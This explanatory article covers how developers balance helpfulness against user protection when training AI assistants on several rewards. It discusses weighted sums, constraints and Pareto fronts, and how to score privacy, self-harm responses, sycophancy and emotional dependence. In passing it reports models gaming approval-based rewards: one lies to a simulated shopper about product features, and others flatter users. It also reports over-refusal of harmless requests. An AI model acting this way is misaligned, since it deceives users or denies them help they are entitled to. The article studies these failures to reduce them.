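# Balancing helpfulness against user protection when training AI assistants on several rewards

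## The problem and the tools needed to state it

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude is a large language model, a system that predicts text piece by piece, that its developer has trained further to answer people's requests. In much of this further training, the model writes replies, a scoring system gives each reply a number, and the developer adjusts the model to make higher-scoring replies more likely. One score rarely covers everything the developer wants, so training uses several at once. Some reward the assistant for doing what the user asked, and others reward it for protecting the user from misleading flattery, emotional dependence, manipulation and loss of privacy. When a reply scores well on one measure and badly on another, the developer has to decide how much of one to give up for the other. How the developer specifies that trade-off affects which behaviour the training can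 produce.

### How training on scores works

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the standard recipe, which OpenAI established in 2022 with InstructGPT. It starts from a base model that can only continue text. Given the question "What is the capital of France?", a base model may continue with a similar question about Germany. Developers first fine-tune it on example questions with good answers, so that it learns to answer questions. Next, people compare two replies to the same prompt (the text the model responds to) and pick the better one. The developers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices by giving each reply a single number. AI judges now supply some of the comparisons.

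The last stage is reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the loop. The company gives the model a prompt, has it write responses, rates them with its reward signals, and updates the model to make the higher-rated responses more likely and the lower-rated ones less likely. The signals cover whether an answer is correct, helpful, safe and in line with the company's written rules for model behaviour, and whether users like it. Training recipes have grown since InstructGPT, though learned preferences remain one component. Lambert describes recent models that go through many rounds of training, including reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, and notes that developers of the leading models have not released the full details.

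A reward model is an imperfect judge, and a model that training pushes hard enough towards high scores will find replies that score well and serve nobody. Developers therefore charge the model for moving away from a fixed earlier copy of itself, the reference model. The charge uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence: for each reply the new model writes, take the logarithm of its probability under the new model divided by its probability under the reference model, and average over replies. The result is zero when the two models behave identically and grows as the new one concentrates on replies the old one seldom gave. With r for the reward and E for an average over prompts and replies, training tries to

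maximise E[r] − β·KL

where β sets the strength of the KL penalty. A large β keeps the model close to where it started, and a small β gives it more freedom to chase reward.

In the standard version of this set-up, Lambert explains, a prompt and its reply make up a complete episode, and the reply does not affect which prompt comes next. This matters for user protection because what the user does the following week, or whether she comes back every night to ask again, affects training only if someone has included it in the score.

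### Protecting the user and protecting others

The task reward, also called helpfulness, scores how well a reply does what the user asked. A user-protection requirement forbids the assistant from harming the user, even if the user asks for the harmful reply. It doesn't cover requests such as help with a phishing e-mail, where the user would be harming people outside the conversation.

Most published experiments on "harmlessness" mix harm to the user with harm to others. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, trained a model on separate scores for helpfulness and harm, and much later work builds on their design. Their annotators marked a reply as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, including self-harm, terrorism, financial crime and cruelty to animals. Their example of the tension between helpfulness and harmlessness is a prompt asking how to become a serial killer.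 *BELLS-O* (2026), a benchmark for systems that supervise language models, has 11 categories, including self-harm, chemical weapons, malware and hate speech. Its manipulation category covers both phishing and psychological manipulation. A model's average score across such categories can improve because it has learned to refuse weapons requests, even if it treats a user in distress the same as before. These experiments are therefore good evidence on how to trade two scores against each other, but weaker evidence that any user is better protected.

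The first practical consequence of this distinction concerns intent. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), an account of Microsoft's attempts to provoke failures in AI products, separates users who deliberately bypass a system's safeguards from users who accidentally trigger harmful output. According to the paper, the accidental case is probably worse, yet most safety research assumes an adversary. OpenAI similarly reported in 2025 that the safety tests that could block its launches mostly concerned malicious users.

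A user can also consent to give up some of her own protection, but not other people's. *Constitutional adapters* (2026) reproduces guidance written for Claude, Anthropic's assistant. When a user's wishes conflict with the wellbeing of third parties, the guidance compares Claude to a contractor who builds what the client wants but follows the safety codes that protect others. When a user wants information that could harm only herself, her consent is one of the things to weigh. A cost score that treats both harms alike will therefore be too strict about harm to the user or too lax about harm to others.

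Harm to the user also depends on who she is. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) collected answers to health and finance questions from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They had another model rate the safety of each answer from 1 to 7, first for a generic user and then for a user whose situation was described. Answers rated 5 ("safe") for the generic user fell to 3 ("somewhat unsafe") for a highly vulnerable one. The exact figures come from a single AI judge that the researchers did not formally validate against human raters, though the drop appeared for all three models and in both subjects. They call what they measured "User Welfare Safety", which is narrower than user protection as defined above. They left out manipulation and sycophancy (flattery and agreement at the expense of accuracy), reasoning that these endanger everyone.

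### When helping and protecting conflict

Many requests raise no conflict between helpfulness and protection. If a user wants a spreadsheet formula, the same reply is best on both scores. In other cases, protecting the user is how the assistant helps. Someone who asks how to lock a former partner out of her own accounts wants protection, and a wrong answer neither helps nor protects her. *HelpBench* (2026) tested advice on privacy, safety and security and found that leading models can give it well, but that one response in ten contained potentially problematic or even harmful advice. *SEAM* (2026) tests AI agents that operate a computer on everyday hazards, such as allergies and medication interactions, that become apparent only when two harmless-looking facts are combined. The failures in both benchmarks come mostly from a lack of competence, so a better model would score higher on both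 helpfulness and protection.

The problem arises when a user asks for something that would hurt her. The helpfulness and protection scores conflict on a prompt when no available reply is best on both. The severity of the conflict therefore depends on which replies the model can write. The conflict is milder for a model that can take a user's worry seriously and give her sound information than for one that can only agree or refuse.

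Refusing does not solve the problem because, as Dai and colleagues observe, a refusal can count as safe while being no use to the person who asked. A developer who gives the harm score too much weight gets over-refusal, where the assistant withholds or dilutes replies that would have been harmless. The guidance in *Constitutional adapters* goes further and tells Claude never to treat an unhelpful reply as automatically safe.

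*BeaverTails* (2023), a dataset of human judgements on replies, found no significant correlation between a reply's helpfulness score and whether annotators had labelled it safe. Dai and colleagues, several of whom also built that dataset, conclude that helpfulness and harmlessness often conflict. Both findings can be true, because scores that agree on some prompts and clash on others can easily average out to no correlation. Only the prompts where they clash are difficult for the developer.

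### What users approve of and what serves them

Users' own ratings don't settle how to balance helpfulness against protection, because people usually rate a reply before its consequences arrive. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) attributes the problem to the design of the training method, in which raters make quick comparisons at the time of the interaction, so training targets immediate approval.

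Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) explain in *RLHS* why training on a user's ratings can favour replies that leave her too optimistic. The value of advice depends on what happens after the user acts on it. When she rates the advice at the end of a chat, she can only predict that outcome, and the advice has just shaped her prediction.

The researchers tested the idea in a simulated shop, where a chatbot could see the features of three products and the customer could not. A customer scored 0 if she bought nothing, −1 if her purchase didn't meet her requirement, and up to 1 if it did, with less for overpaying. The researchers trained Llama-2-7B, a small open model from 2023, on preferences that raters gave right after the chat. Satisfaction rose steadily while the customers' real benefit fell below zero. In one exchange, the model falsely told a customer who needed an 8K screen that two of the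 products had one. When raters first saw a simulated outcome of the purchase, real benefit rose and ended up positive. A language model played both customer and rater in these training runs, so they show that the mechanism can operate but provide little evidence of how often it does.

Data from real users suggest the same thing, though less conclusively. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) rated 1.5 million conversations with Claude for their potential to distort a user's beliefs, replace her value judgements or take over decisions that ought to express her values. Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe potential to distort beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In a separate set of conversations with user feedback, those with moderate or severe potential of this kind received thumbs-up ratings at a higher rate than usual. That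 may reflect a gap between short-term preference and long-term interest, but Sharma and colleagues also allow that some people have a lasting wish to defer. OpenAI also used thumbs-up data as one of the reward signals for its GPT-4o update of April 2025, which it withdrew within days for sycophancy.

A rating given on the spot is a proxy, a measurable score used in place of what the developer wants. Over-optimisation means continuing to raise a proxy after the thing it stands for has stopped improving, and the simulated shop is a clear example. If the task reward comes from immediate approval, it may sometimes reward harm to the user, so the protection score has to detect that harm from something other than her approval.

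### Policies, weights and limits

A policy is the assistant seen as a rule that gives each possible reply y to a prompt x a probability, π(y|x). For any one prompt these probabilities sum to 1. Write h(x,y) for the task reward of a reply. Write c(x,y) for its protection cost, the score for how far the reply breaks a user-protection requirement, with higher values worse. The policy's average cost is

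E[c] = Σₓ p(x) Σᵧ π(y|x)·c(x,y)

where p(x) is the share of prompts that are x, and E[h] is the same average for the task reward.

Scalarisation means turning several scores into one number to maximise. Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2014), in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*, define it as a function from a policy's list of values to a single value, and the simplest such function is a weighted sum. For an assistant with one protection cost, training would

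maximise E[h] − λE[c] − β·KL

The weight λ is the amount of task reward that one unit of protection cost cancels. At λ = 2, a reply with a cost of 0.5 needs 1.0 more task reward to score the same overall as a reply with zero cost. Agnihotri, Ramachandran and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization*, ask what a setting such as "0.6 helpful, 0.4 safe" is supposed to imply. These weights give λ = 0.4/0.6, so one unit of cost cancels two-thirds of a unit of task reward. Whether that is strict or lenient depends on what a unit of each score represents, which the weights don't specify.

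The alternative is to set a limit d, the highest average cost the developer will allow, and to

maximise E[h] − β·KL subject to E[c] ≤ d

*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) states the problem in this form, with a different letter for the limit, and *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) uses the same condition on average cost. When there are several requirements, each cost has its own weight or limit. When training tunes λ until the policy meets a limit, λ is called a Lagrange multiplier.

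Under a weighted sum, enough extra helpfulness can outweigh any protection cost. Under a limit, as Roijers and colleagues explain, a policy that breaks a constraint ranks below every policy that meets all of them, however well it does otherwise. The limit applies to an average, though, so under a policy with E[c] ≤ 0.1, one reply in ten can still have a cost of 1 if the other nine have a cost of 0. Dai and colleagues first wrote down a stricter condition, that every reply to every prompt stay within the limit, but gave it up because reinforcement learning has no straightforward way to guarantee it.

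The last definition needs neither a weight nor a limit. A policy π is Pareto optimal when no other policy does better on one score without doing worse on another, that is, when there is no π′ with

E[h] under π′ ≥ E[h] under π, and E[c] under π′ ≤ E[c] under π,

where at least one of the inequalities is strict. All the Pareto optimal policies together form the Pareto front. A developer who has picked a policy off the front is giving something away for nothing. On the front, every gain in helpfulness costs some protection, and the definition is silent on which trade to make. Roijers and colleagues point out that people find it much harder to weigh hypothetical trade-offs than to choose among actual alternatives, which is a reason to map the front before settling on weights.

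### An example with three replies

A user writes that she has decided to stop taking a prescribed medicine, and she wants the assistant to support her decision. Suppose the assistant has three possible replies: A agrees and encourages her, B discusses the risks of stopping and what to ask her doctor, and C declines to discuss it. The example has two versions, which differ only in how well the assistant writes reply B. In version 1, reply B is clear and addresses her reasons. In version 2, it is vague, so it helps her less and leaves her more likely to stop without advice. The scores for these replies are invented for illustration.

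| Reply | Task reward h | Protection cost c |
|---|---|---|
| A: agrees and encourages her | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| B in version 1: good discussion of the risks | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| B in version 2: weak discussion of the risks | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| C: declines | 0.1 | 0 |

Reply A has the highest task reward because it is exactly what she asked for, and she would probably give it a thumbs-up too. The zero for reply C is a simplification, since a refusal may leave her to stop the medicine without advice. A policy for this prompt assigns a probability to each of the three replies, so it could, for instance, give B most of the time and C otherwise.

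We can plot the three replies on a graph, with task reward on the horizontal axis and protection cost on the vertical axis. The ideal reply, fully helpful and harmless, would be in the bottom right corner, but none of the three is there. Reply A is in the top right corner, and reply C is on the bottom edge, near the left. In version 1, reply B is well below the straight line between A and C, towards the ideal corner. In version 2, it is slightly above that line.

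## Turning protection requirements into scores

In the medicine example, the protection costs were given as 1.0 for reply A, 0.2 for the good version of reply B and 0 for reply C. In practice, a developer has to score a very large number of replies. The developer first has to write down the requirement, decide how much of a user's history to judge at once, and choose who or what does the judging.

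### Writing a requirement that two judges can apply

"Don't encourage dependence" is too vague to score, since two careful readers will draw the line in different places. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes the company's taxonomies, which are written guides to what sensitive conversations look like and which replies the company wants. The taxonomy for emotional reliance separates healthy use from signs that a user is attached to the model at the expense of their relationships, wellbeing or obligations. A judge can look for those signs in a transcript.

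A developer can check whether a guide is clear enough by having several people apply it separately and comparing their answers. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), researchers worked with psychologists and psychiatrists on criteria for replies to users who show symptoms of psychosis. Human raters agreed substantially with one another. The researchers then compared a language model's answers with the raters' consensus and judged that the model might be a viable substitute. The raters were not clinical experts, though, so their agreement is good evidence that the criteria are clear but weaker evidence that they identify harmful replies.

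A requirement for the medicine example might read: "The reply does not endorse stopping a prescribed medicine before the user has spoken to her doctor." Reply A breaks this requirement but replies B and C do not, so a judge who applied it literally would give B and C a cost of 0. The 0.2 for reply B must come from a forecast that some users will stop the medicine even after reading a fair account of the risks. Any judge can check the reply's text for a broken rule, but checking the forecast requires knowing what users do next.

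### Unit, frequency and severity

Training usually scores one reply at a time, but it could also score a whole conversation, or one user's conversations over months. The choice changes how large a problem looks. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week show signs of heightened emotional attachment to it, but only 0.03% of messages do. An average over messages therefore gives emotional attachment a fifth of the weight that an average over users would. For possible signs of psychosis or mania, the estimates were 0.07% of users and 0.01% of messages. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) reported over 400 million weekly users in early 2025, and 0.15% of that is at least 600,000 people. OpenAI warns that its estimates may change materially, because these conversations are so rare that a small difference in method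 can change the figures a lot.

The unit also determines how much context a judge has. An ordinary question can mean something different if the user showed signs of distress earlier, possibly in a separate chat. A judge that saw only the last message might have no reason to prefer the safer reply. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes that carry such context into later chats. After the company introduced these summaries and related changes to training, safe responses improved by 39% in its internal tests of suicide and self-harm cases spread over several chats.

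When a score covers more than one message, the developer needs a rule for combining the results from each message. Phang and colleagues used a language model to look for 25 emotional cues, such as the assistant calling the user by a pet name. In one version of the method, a cue in any single message was enough to flag the whole conversation. Long conversations are more likely to be flagged by mistake under that rule, and the researchers adjusted for this in a separate analysis.

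Developers need to record the frequency and severity of harm separately. If the protection penalty is a forecast of harm, it equals the probability of harm times its severity. Reply B gets a penalty of 0.2 whether one user in five goes on to suffer harm of severity 1 or two in five suffer harm half as severe. A developer who would treat those cases differently can't tell them apart from the penalty alone.

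OpenAI reported that its October 2025 update to GPT-5 cut replies that "do not fully comply" with its taxonomies by 65% to 80%. This measure counts a reply that omits a crisis line the same as one that encourages a suicide plan, so the total could drop by two-thirds while the worst replies stayed as common as before. A severity scale would show the difference, but judges would then have to agree on how badly a reply fails as well as whether it fails.

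### Choosing an instrument

Reinforcement learning needs a score for each reply the model tries. Experts are too slow and expensive to score them all, so the developer relies on automated scorers and uses expert labels mostly to build or check them. One option is a trained classifier, a small model fitted to labelled examples. It is fast and cheap to run, but its accuracy depends on the quality of its labels. The other is a model judge, a large language model that compares the reply with a written rubric, which the developer can revise without collecting new labels.

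Surveys and randomised trials need people who have used the assistant. A survey can reach thousands of users but records only what they notice and choose to report. In a randomised trial, each participant gets a randomly chosen version of the assistant, so a difference between the groups that is too large to be due to chance must come from the version. Trials are therefore the best way to show that the assistant's behaviour caused a harm. A trial takes weeks and can't score individual replies, but it can identify a harmful behaviour that an automated judge can then check for during training.

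### Privacy

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Aligning Personalized Conversational Recommendation Agents with Users' Privacy Preferences*, build on contextual integrity, the theory that privacy depends on whether information flows in the way its context calls for. The theory describes a flow by whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what type it is, and on what terms it passes. Suppose the user in the medicine example returns a week later to ask about side effects, and the assistant brings up her decision to stop. She may want it to do that. But if the assistant mentions the same decision in an e-mail it drafts to her employer, the flow is a serious breach, even though only the recipient and the terms have changed.

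During training, a developer can write scenarios that specify all five features and have a model judge mark whether the reply passes on something it shouldn't. The judge should score the flow, since a sentence that is harmless in one e-mail can be a breach in another.

An assistant usually learns whether a particular user objects to an action only after taking it. In a position paper, Zhang and colleagues treat the user's preference as a hidden function that the assistant estimates from her feedback, which may be explicit ("Do not use my location") or implicit, as when she rewords a question to reveal less. The function is positive when the user thinks an action's benefit outweighs its privacy risk, so it already includes helpfulness. This makes it hard to use as a separate measure of protection, because a developer who added it to the task reward would count the benefit twice. Feedback is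 also unreliable, because people who say they care about privacy often act otherwise.

Scores miss some of the harm. Zhang and colleagues describe attacks that trick an assistant into revealing its stored history of a user. If an attack happens a year after a reply led the user to share the information, nothing connects the harm to that reply.

Privacy can also conflict with other kinds of protection. A safety summary records someone's mental state, and OpenAI keeps these summaries for a limited time and uses them only for serious safety concerns. A single protection score would hide this tradeoff, so privacy and safety need separate penalties.

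### Self-harm risk and disagreement among experts

A model judge with a clinical rubric can score whether a reply recognises danger, withholds harmful details and directs the person to help. In OpenAI's automated tests on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, the updated GPT-5 scored 91% compliant, against 77% for the previous version. Clinicians who reviewed 630 replies found 52% fewer undesired answers from the updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o, an older model. The clinicians' review can't confirm the size of the improvement in the automated tests because the two used different baselines, and both results come from OpenAI, which makes the models.

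The conversations behind these tests are uncommon. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent. Because this estimate only covers how many users raise the subject, the developer needs to measure separately how often the assistant answers them badly.

OpenAI also reported how often its clinicians reached the same verdict on whether a reply was desirable: between 71% and 77% of the time across mental health, suicide and emotional reliance. This puts a ceiling on how accurate any score can be. Suppose two clinicians agree on a share *a* of replies. Wherever they disagree, a yes-or-no score must match one and contradict the other. Even if the score is right on every reply where they agree, its accuracy averaged over the two clinicians is at most

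a + (1 − a)/2 = (1 + a)/2

When agreement is 71% to 77%, a judge's accuracy can reach at most about 86% to 89%. A judge with a higher reported accuracy must have been measured against something different, such as a consensus reached after discussion or a test set without the disputed cases.

Raw agreement can also overstate how consistent experts are. Two clinicians who each marked 85% of replies desirable at random would agree on about 75% of them (0.85² + 0.15²). Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) used a stricter measure in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*. Three psychiatrists used a shared eight-factor rubric to rate 360 replies from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 to invented mental health prompts. The researchers then calculated the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between the replies.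 It would be 1 if the psychiatrists always agreed. It was between 0.087 and 0.295, below the 0.40 that researchers usually treat as the minimum acceptable level. The psychiatrists disagreed most about suicide and self-harm.

The psychiatrists differed in consistent directions rather than at random, by as much as 1.69 points on a five-point scale. In interviews, they explained their ratings by different clinical philosophies: one put safety first, another put keeping the person engaged first, and the third gave more weight to cultural context. A larger panel would average away random error, but with this kind of disagreement it might only produce a more precise average of incompatible views. Jafari and colleagues present the study as proof that such disagreement exists, and a panel of three can't show how psychiatrists as a whole would divide.

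That average can change which reply looks safer. In the medicine example, suppose a safety-first clinician gives reply B a cost of 0.3 and reply C, which declines to discuss the matter, a cost of 0. A clinician who cares most about engagement gives B 0.1 and C 0.6, because a refusal leaves the user alone with her decision. The averages are 0.2 for B and 0.3 for C, so declining now looks worse than discussing. The original table's cost of 0 for C matches the first clinician's judgment. Jafari and colleagues recommend methods that preserve the disagreement, and the simplest is to keep the two costs separate and decide openly how much each should count.

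The raters in the psychosis study agreed with each other much more closely. Its criteria may have been easier to apply, or raters without clinical training may have held fewer conflicting philosophies.

None of these scores measures what the person did next. The outcome is usually unknown once someone closes the chat, and it would be unethical to run a trial that assigned people in danger to a worse reply.

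### Sycophancy

Earlier tests of sycophancy mostly measured whether a model would agree with a false statement. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues studied a broader form, in which the assistant affirms what the user has done. They used a model judge, checked against human raters, to classify the replies. The endorsement rate was the number of replies that affirmed the user's action divided by the number that took an explicit position on it. Across 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude, Gemini and Llama, the assistants affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did.

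One dataset came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose 2,000 posts where the community had decided that the writer was in the wrong. The models still affirmed the writer's actions in 51% of these cases on average. In a separate set of statements about harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature, the rate was 47%.

A developer can run this measurement during training wherever an independent verdict exists. However, it leaves out the many replies that take no explicit side. For 3,027 general advice questions, the median model's endorsement rate was based on 885 replies. The researchers also found that readers often took neutral replies as approval, so the score probably misses some of the flattery.

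Cheng and colleagues ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States to test whether endorsement changes people. In two, 1,605 people imagined themselves in a dispute where most outsiders would have blamed them, then read a reply that either took their side or didn't. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict they had been in with a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model for eight rounds. Participants then rated, on seven-point scales, how right they had been and how willing they were to make amends.

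| Effect of the sycophantic version | Imagined disputes | Real conflicts, live chat |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in being right | up 62% and 43% | up 25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | down 28% and 21% | down 10% |

Participants rated the sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher in quality and were more willing to come back for advice. As in the simulated shop, training on immediate approval would reward the wrong replies. The effect on participants' judgement did not change significantly with a warm or neutral tone, or when they were told that a human had written the reply. A score based on gushing language would therefore not measure the harm, and training an assistant to lower that score could teach it to flatter users in a more neutral tone.

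The experiments compared replies that took the user's side with replies that disapproved of her, with no neutral condition, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from flattery raising people's confidence and how much from criticism lowering it. In the live chats, nobody could check who had been right. The experiments give developers good reason to penalize unwarranted endorsement, but they measured intentions straight after one interaction, so the effect on a friendship a year later is unknown. Where people disagree about who was at fault, developers also have no verdict to score the reply against.

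### Emotional dependence

The reply "I'm here whenever you want to talk" may comfort a user on one bad night but encourage dependence by the hundredth. The score c(x,y) depends only on the prompt x and the reply y, so if she types the same words on both nights and the judge is given nothing else, both replies get the same score, which is wrong for at least one of them. Adding her chat history to the prompt helps, but the harm also includes losing touch with her friends, which the text doesn't show.

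The best evidence of how this builds up comes from Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They altered the internal activity of Llama-3.1-70B, an open model, to make five versions that ranged from cold and formal to strongly relationship-seeking. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to one of these versions for five to ten minutes every weekday over four weeks. Another 1,506 people had only one conversation.

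At the first session, participants found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the distant ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap was 4 points. Attachment, however, grew. Sadness when conversations ended was 6 points higher on average with the relationship-seeking versions, and it rose faster over the month. Much of that rise came in the last week, when participants were about to lose access. Four weeks of use brought no discernible benefit to their psychological or social health. Growing attachment without a matching benefit is a warning sign, but it doesn't prove lasting damage. Kirk and colleagues conclude that short-term ratings, like those used in training, overestimate how much people will like relationship-seeking behaviour in the long run.

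By contrast, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) detected no significant effects of chat mode or conversation type on loneliness, social contact with real people, emotional dependence or problematic use. The four-week trial, by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, assigned 981 people to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to open-ended, personal or non-personal conversations. It covered more than 300,000 messages.

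Phang and colleagues, several of whom also worked on that trial, report that the heaviest users showed more signs of dependence. But participants chose how much to use the chatbot, and lonely people may have used it more, so the correlation can't show that use caused the dependence. Both trials also varied the topic, with different results. Kirk and colleagues assigned some people to emotional and personal topics and others to debates about UK policy. The emotional conversations raised reliance on the assistant, which includes acting on its advice, by about 9 points, while the relationship-seeking versions of the assistant raised it by about 3. Fang and colleagues divided the topics differently and used different measures, so the results don't refute each other. A developer who wants to limit dependence therefore has reason to score the assistant's relationship-building behaviour and to check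 its replies in emotional conversations separately.

An automated judge can score relationship-building during training. Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rate 100 models for relationship-seeking on a ten-point scale, and the ratings rose by about one point a year between 2023 and 2025. But attachment in the trial peaked with the moderately relationship-seeking versions, so a protection penalty that simply rose with the rating would be largest for extreme behaviour that people found off-putting.

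Manir and Oates (2026), in *Care-Conditioned Neuromodulation for Autonomy-Preserving Supportive Dialogue Agents*, tried to score dependence more directly. They trained small classifiers on synthetic dialogues to score dependency, coercion and two desirable qualities, then used them to pick the best of several candidate replies. The combined score rose by 0.25 over the baseline, but about four-fifths of the gain came from lower coercion. The dependency score fell only from 2.33 to 2.30. The same classifiers chose and graded the replies, and in the human check, a single annotator preferred the chosen reply in 14 of 24 cases. The method gives developers an easily computed score to use in training, but there is little evidence yet that the score tracks dependence in real users.

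Only a longer study could show how attachment develops after the first month. Nobody can observe how a particular user would have spent those evenings without the assistant.

### Scores for the four requirements

| Requirement | Unit | Instrument during training | Instrument afterwards | Left unmeasured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | One flow of information to one recipient | Model judge, on scenarios that specify all five features of the flow | Users' corrections and surveys | Wishes the user never expressed; misuse long after disclosure |
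| Response to self-harm risk | Reply, read with the user's relevant history | Model judge with a rubric written by clinicians | Expert labels on a sample of real or realistic conversations | What the person did next |
| Sycophancy | Reply to a question that has an independent verdict | Model judge that detects endorsement | Randomised experiment on users' judgement | Replies that take no explicit side; disputes without a verdict; lasting effects on relationships |
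| Emotional dependence | One user over months | Model judge or classifier for relationship-seeking behaviour | Randomised trial with repeated surveys | Effects beyond the length of the trial; how the user would have lived without the assistant |

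## Combining the scores: weighted sum, product, gate or limit

A developer who trains on several scores for each reply has to choose a rule for combining them. Every rule implies an exchange rate, which is the extra task reward that makes up for a one-point drop in the protection score.

The table compares five rules for combining one task reward h with one protection cost c, leaving out the KL penalty. The safety score s is 1 − c, so it runs from 0 for the most harmful reply to 1 for a harmless one. The last column applies each rule to version 1 of the medicine example, where reply A encourages the user to stop her medicine, B discusses the risks well and C declines.

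| Rule | What training favours | Exchange rate | Choice in version 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | Highest h − λc | λ, for every reply | A if λ is below 0.5, B from 0.5 to 2.5, C above 2.5 |
| Product | Highest h·s | h/s, which varies by reply | B |
| Gate | Highest h among replies with c ≤ t; the rest get 0 | Zero below t; no task reward is enough to cross t | C if t is below 0.2, B from 0.2 up to 1, A at 1 |
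| Strict priority | Lowest c; h only breaks ties | No task reward is enough | C |
| Limit on the average | Highest E[h] with E[c] ≤ d | Depends on d | B if d is 0.2, otherwise usually a mixture |

### Weighted sums

In version 1, reply A scores 1 − λ, B scores 0.6 − 0.2λ and C scores 0.1. Moving from B to A adds 0.4 to the task reward and 0.8λ to the penalty, so it raises the score only if λ is below 0.5. Moving from C to B adds 0.5 to the task reward and 0.2λ to the penalty, so it raises the score as long as λ is below 2.5.

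Because the exchange rate is constant, very different replies can get the same score. At λ = 1, B scores 0.4, and so would a reply with a task reward of 1.0 and a cost of 0.6. GRPO, a widely used training algorithm, compares each reply with others to the same prompt. *BalCapRL* (2026), a paper on training models to caption images, proves that plain GRPO gives two replies the same training signal if they have the same weighted sum.

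Rescaling one score also changes its weight. Suppose λ is 1 and the developer switches to a judge whose costs run from 0 to 10 instead of 0 to 1. Under the old judge, A, B and C scored 0, 0.4 and 0.1, so training favoured B. Now they score −9, −1.4 and 0.1, and training favours C. λ is still 1, but the cost counts ten times as much. To keep the old balance, the developer would have to divide λ by 10.

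A difference in spread between the scores has the same effect but is harder to notice. GRPO adds up the scores and then divides by the standard deviation of the total. *Two is better than one* (2026) explains that the score with the larger spread dominates, and the other's influence shrinks by exactly the ratio of their standard deviations. In a worked example in *CorrGRPO* (2026), one of the three rewards accounts for about 91% of the total's variance.

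In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) propose normalising each score separately before applying the weights. For each prompt, they take a group of replies, subtract the group's average from each score and divide by the group's standard deviation, so the judge's units no longer matter. However, the exchange rate in the original units becomes λ times the standard deviation of h divided by that of c, so it varies by prompt.

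If the group in version 1 contains one copy of each reply, the standard deviations are 0.45 for task reward and 0.53 for cost, so λ = 1 acts like 0.85. For a prompt with the same three task rewards but costs of only 0.02, 0.01 and 0, λ = 1 acts like 45, and a reply with a task reward of 0.6 scores higher than one with 1.0 because its cost is 0.01 lower. Normalising replaces one hidden weight with another, which is largest where the replies hardly differ in harm.

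Correlated scores also distort the total. *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that positively correlated rewards strengthen each other's influence. If the same replies tend to score badly for sycophancy and for dependence, a developer who penalises both may be penalising one underlying behaviour more than intended.

Weights can also fail when one score is much easier to improve than another. Liu and colleagues found that, on reasoning tasks with length limits, the model often concentrates on the easier score whatever the weights. Declining to answer is an easy way to improve a protection score, so over-refusal may sometimes have the same cause.

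### Setting the weights from a ranking

A developer who doesn't know what λ should be may still know which replies are better. In the medicine example, most people would probably rank B first, C second and A last. C beats A only if λ is above 0.9, and B beats C only if λ is below 2.5, so the ranking narrows λ to that range without anyone having to think about units.

*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI did this on a larger scale. The researchers started with a reward model trained only on helpfulness and added a weighted sum of about 20 features. Most features were a grading model's estimate of the probability that a simple statement about the reply was true, such as "the reply refuses" or "the reply criticises the user". For each of about 6,700 prompts, the researchers generated four replies of known quality, from ideal to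 unacceptable. They then fitted the weights so that, as far as possible, each reply scored at least one point more than any reply ranked below it. The fitting takes a couple of minutes on a laptop, and the researchers labelled only 518 replies by hand, to tune the grader's instructions.

They compared the result with a model trained on helpfulness alone and with one that also learned from human safety ratings. Researchers on the team graded the replies without knowing which model had written them:

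| Training | Replies without disallowed content | Acceptable requests not refused |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| With human safety ratings | 100% | 84.7% |
| With rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% |

Mu and colleagues summarise each row with an F1 score, the harmonic mean of the two percentages, and rule-based rewards score highest, at 97.1. But this score is itself a combination of helpfulness and safety that weights them equally. By this measure, the model with no safety training (95.8) does better than the one with human safety ratings (91.7). A developer who considers a disallowed reply much worse than a needless refusal would choose differently. The test also included only 70 prompts that called for a firm refusal, so the gap between 97.3% and 100% comes from a few replies.

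Self-harm was one of the four subjects in these experiments. When a user asked for methods, the ideal reply acknowledged the user's emotional state and declined to provide any. The models handled this style of reply poorly at first, but improved after the researchers raised the share of such prompts in training, and the other safety results did not get worse. The mix of prompts is another hidden weight, because a requirement that rarely comes up in training has little influence on the average that training maximises.

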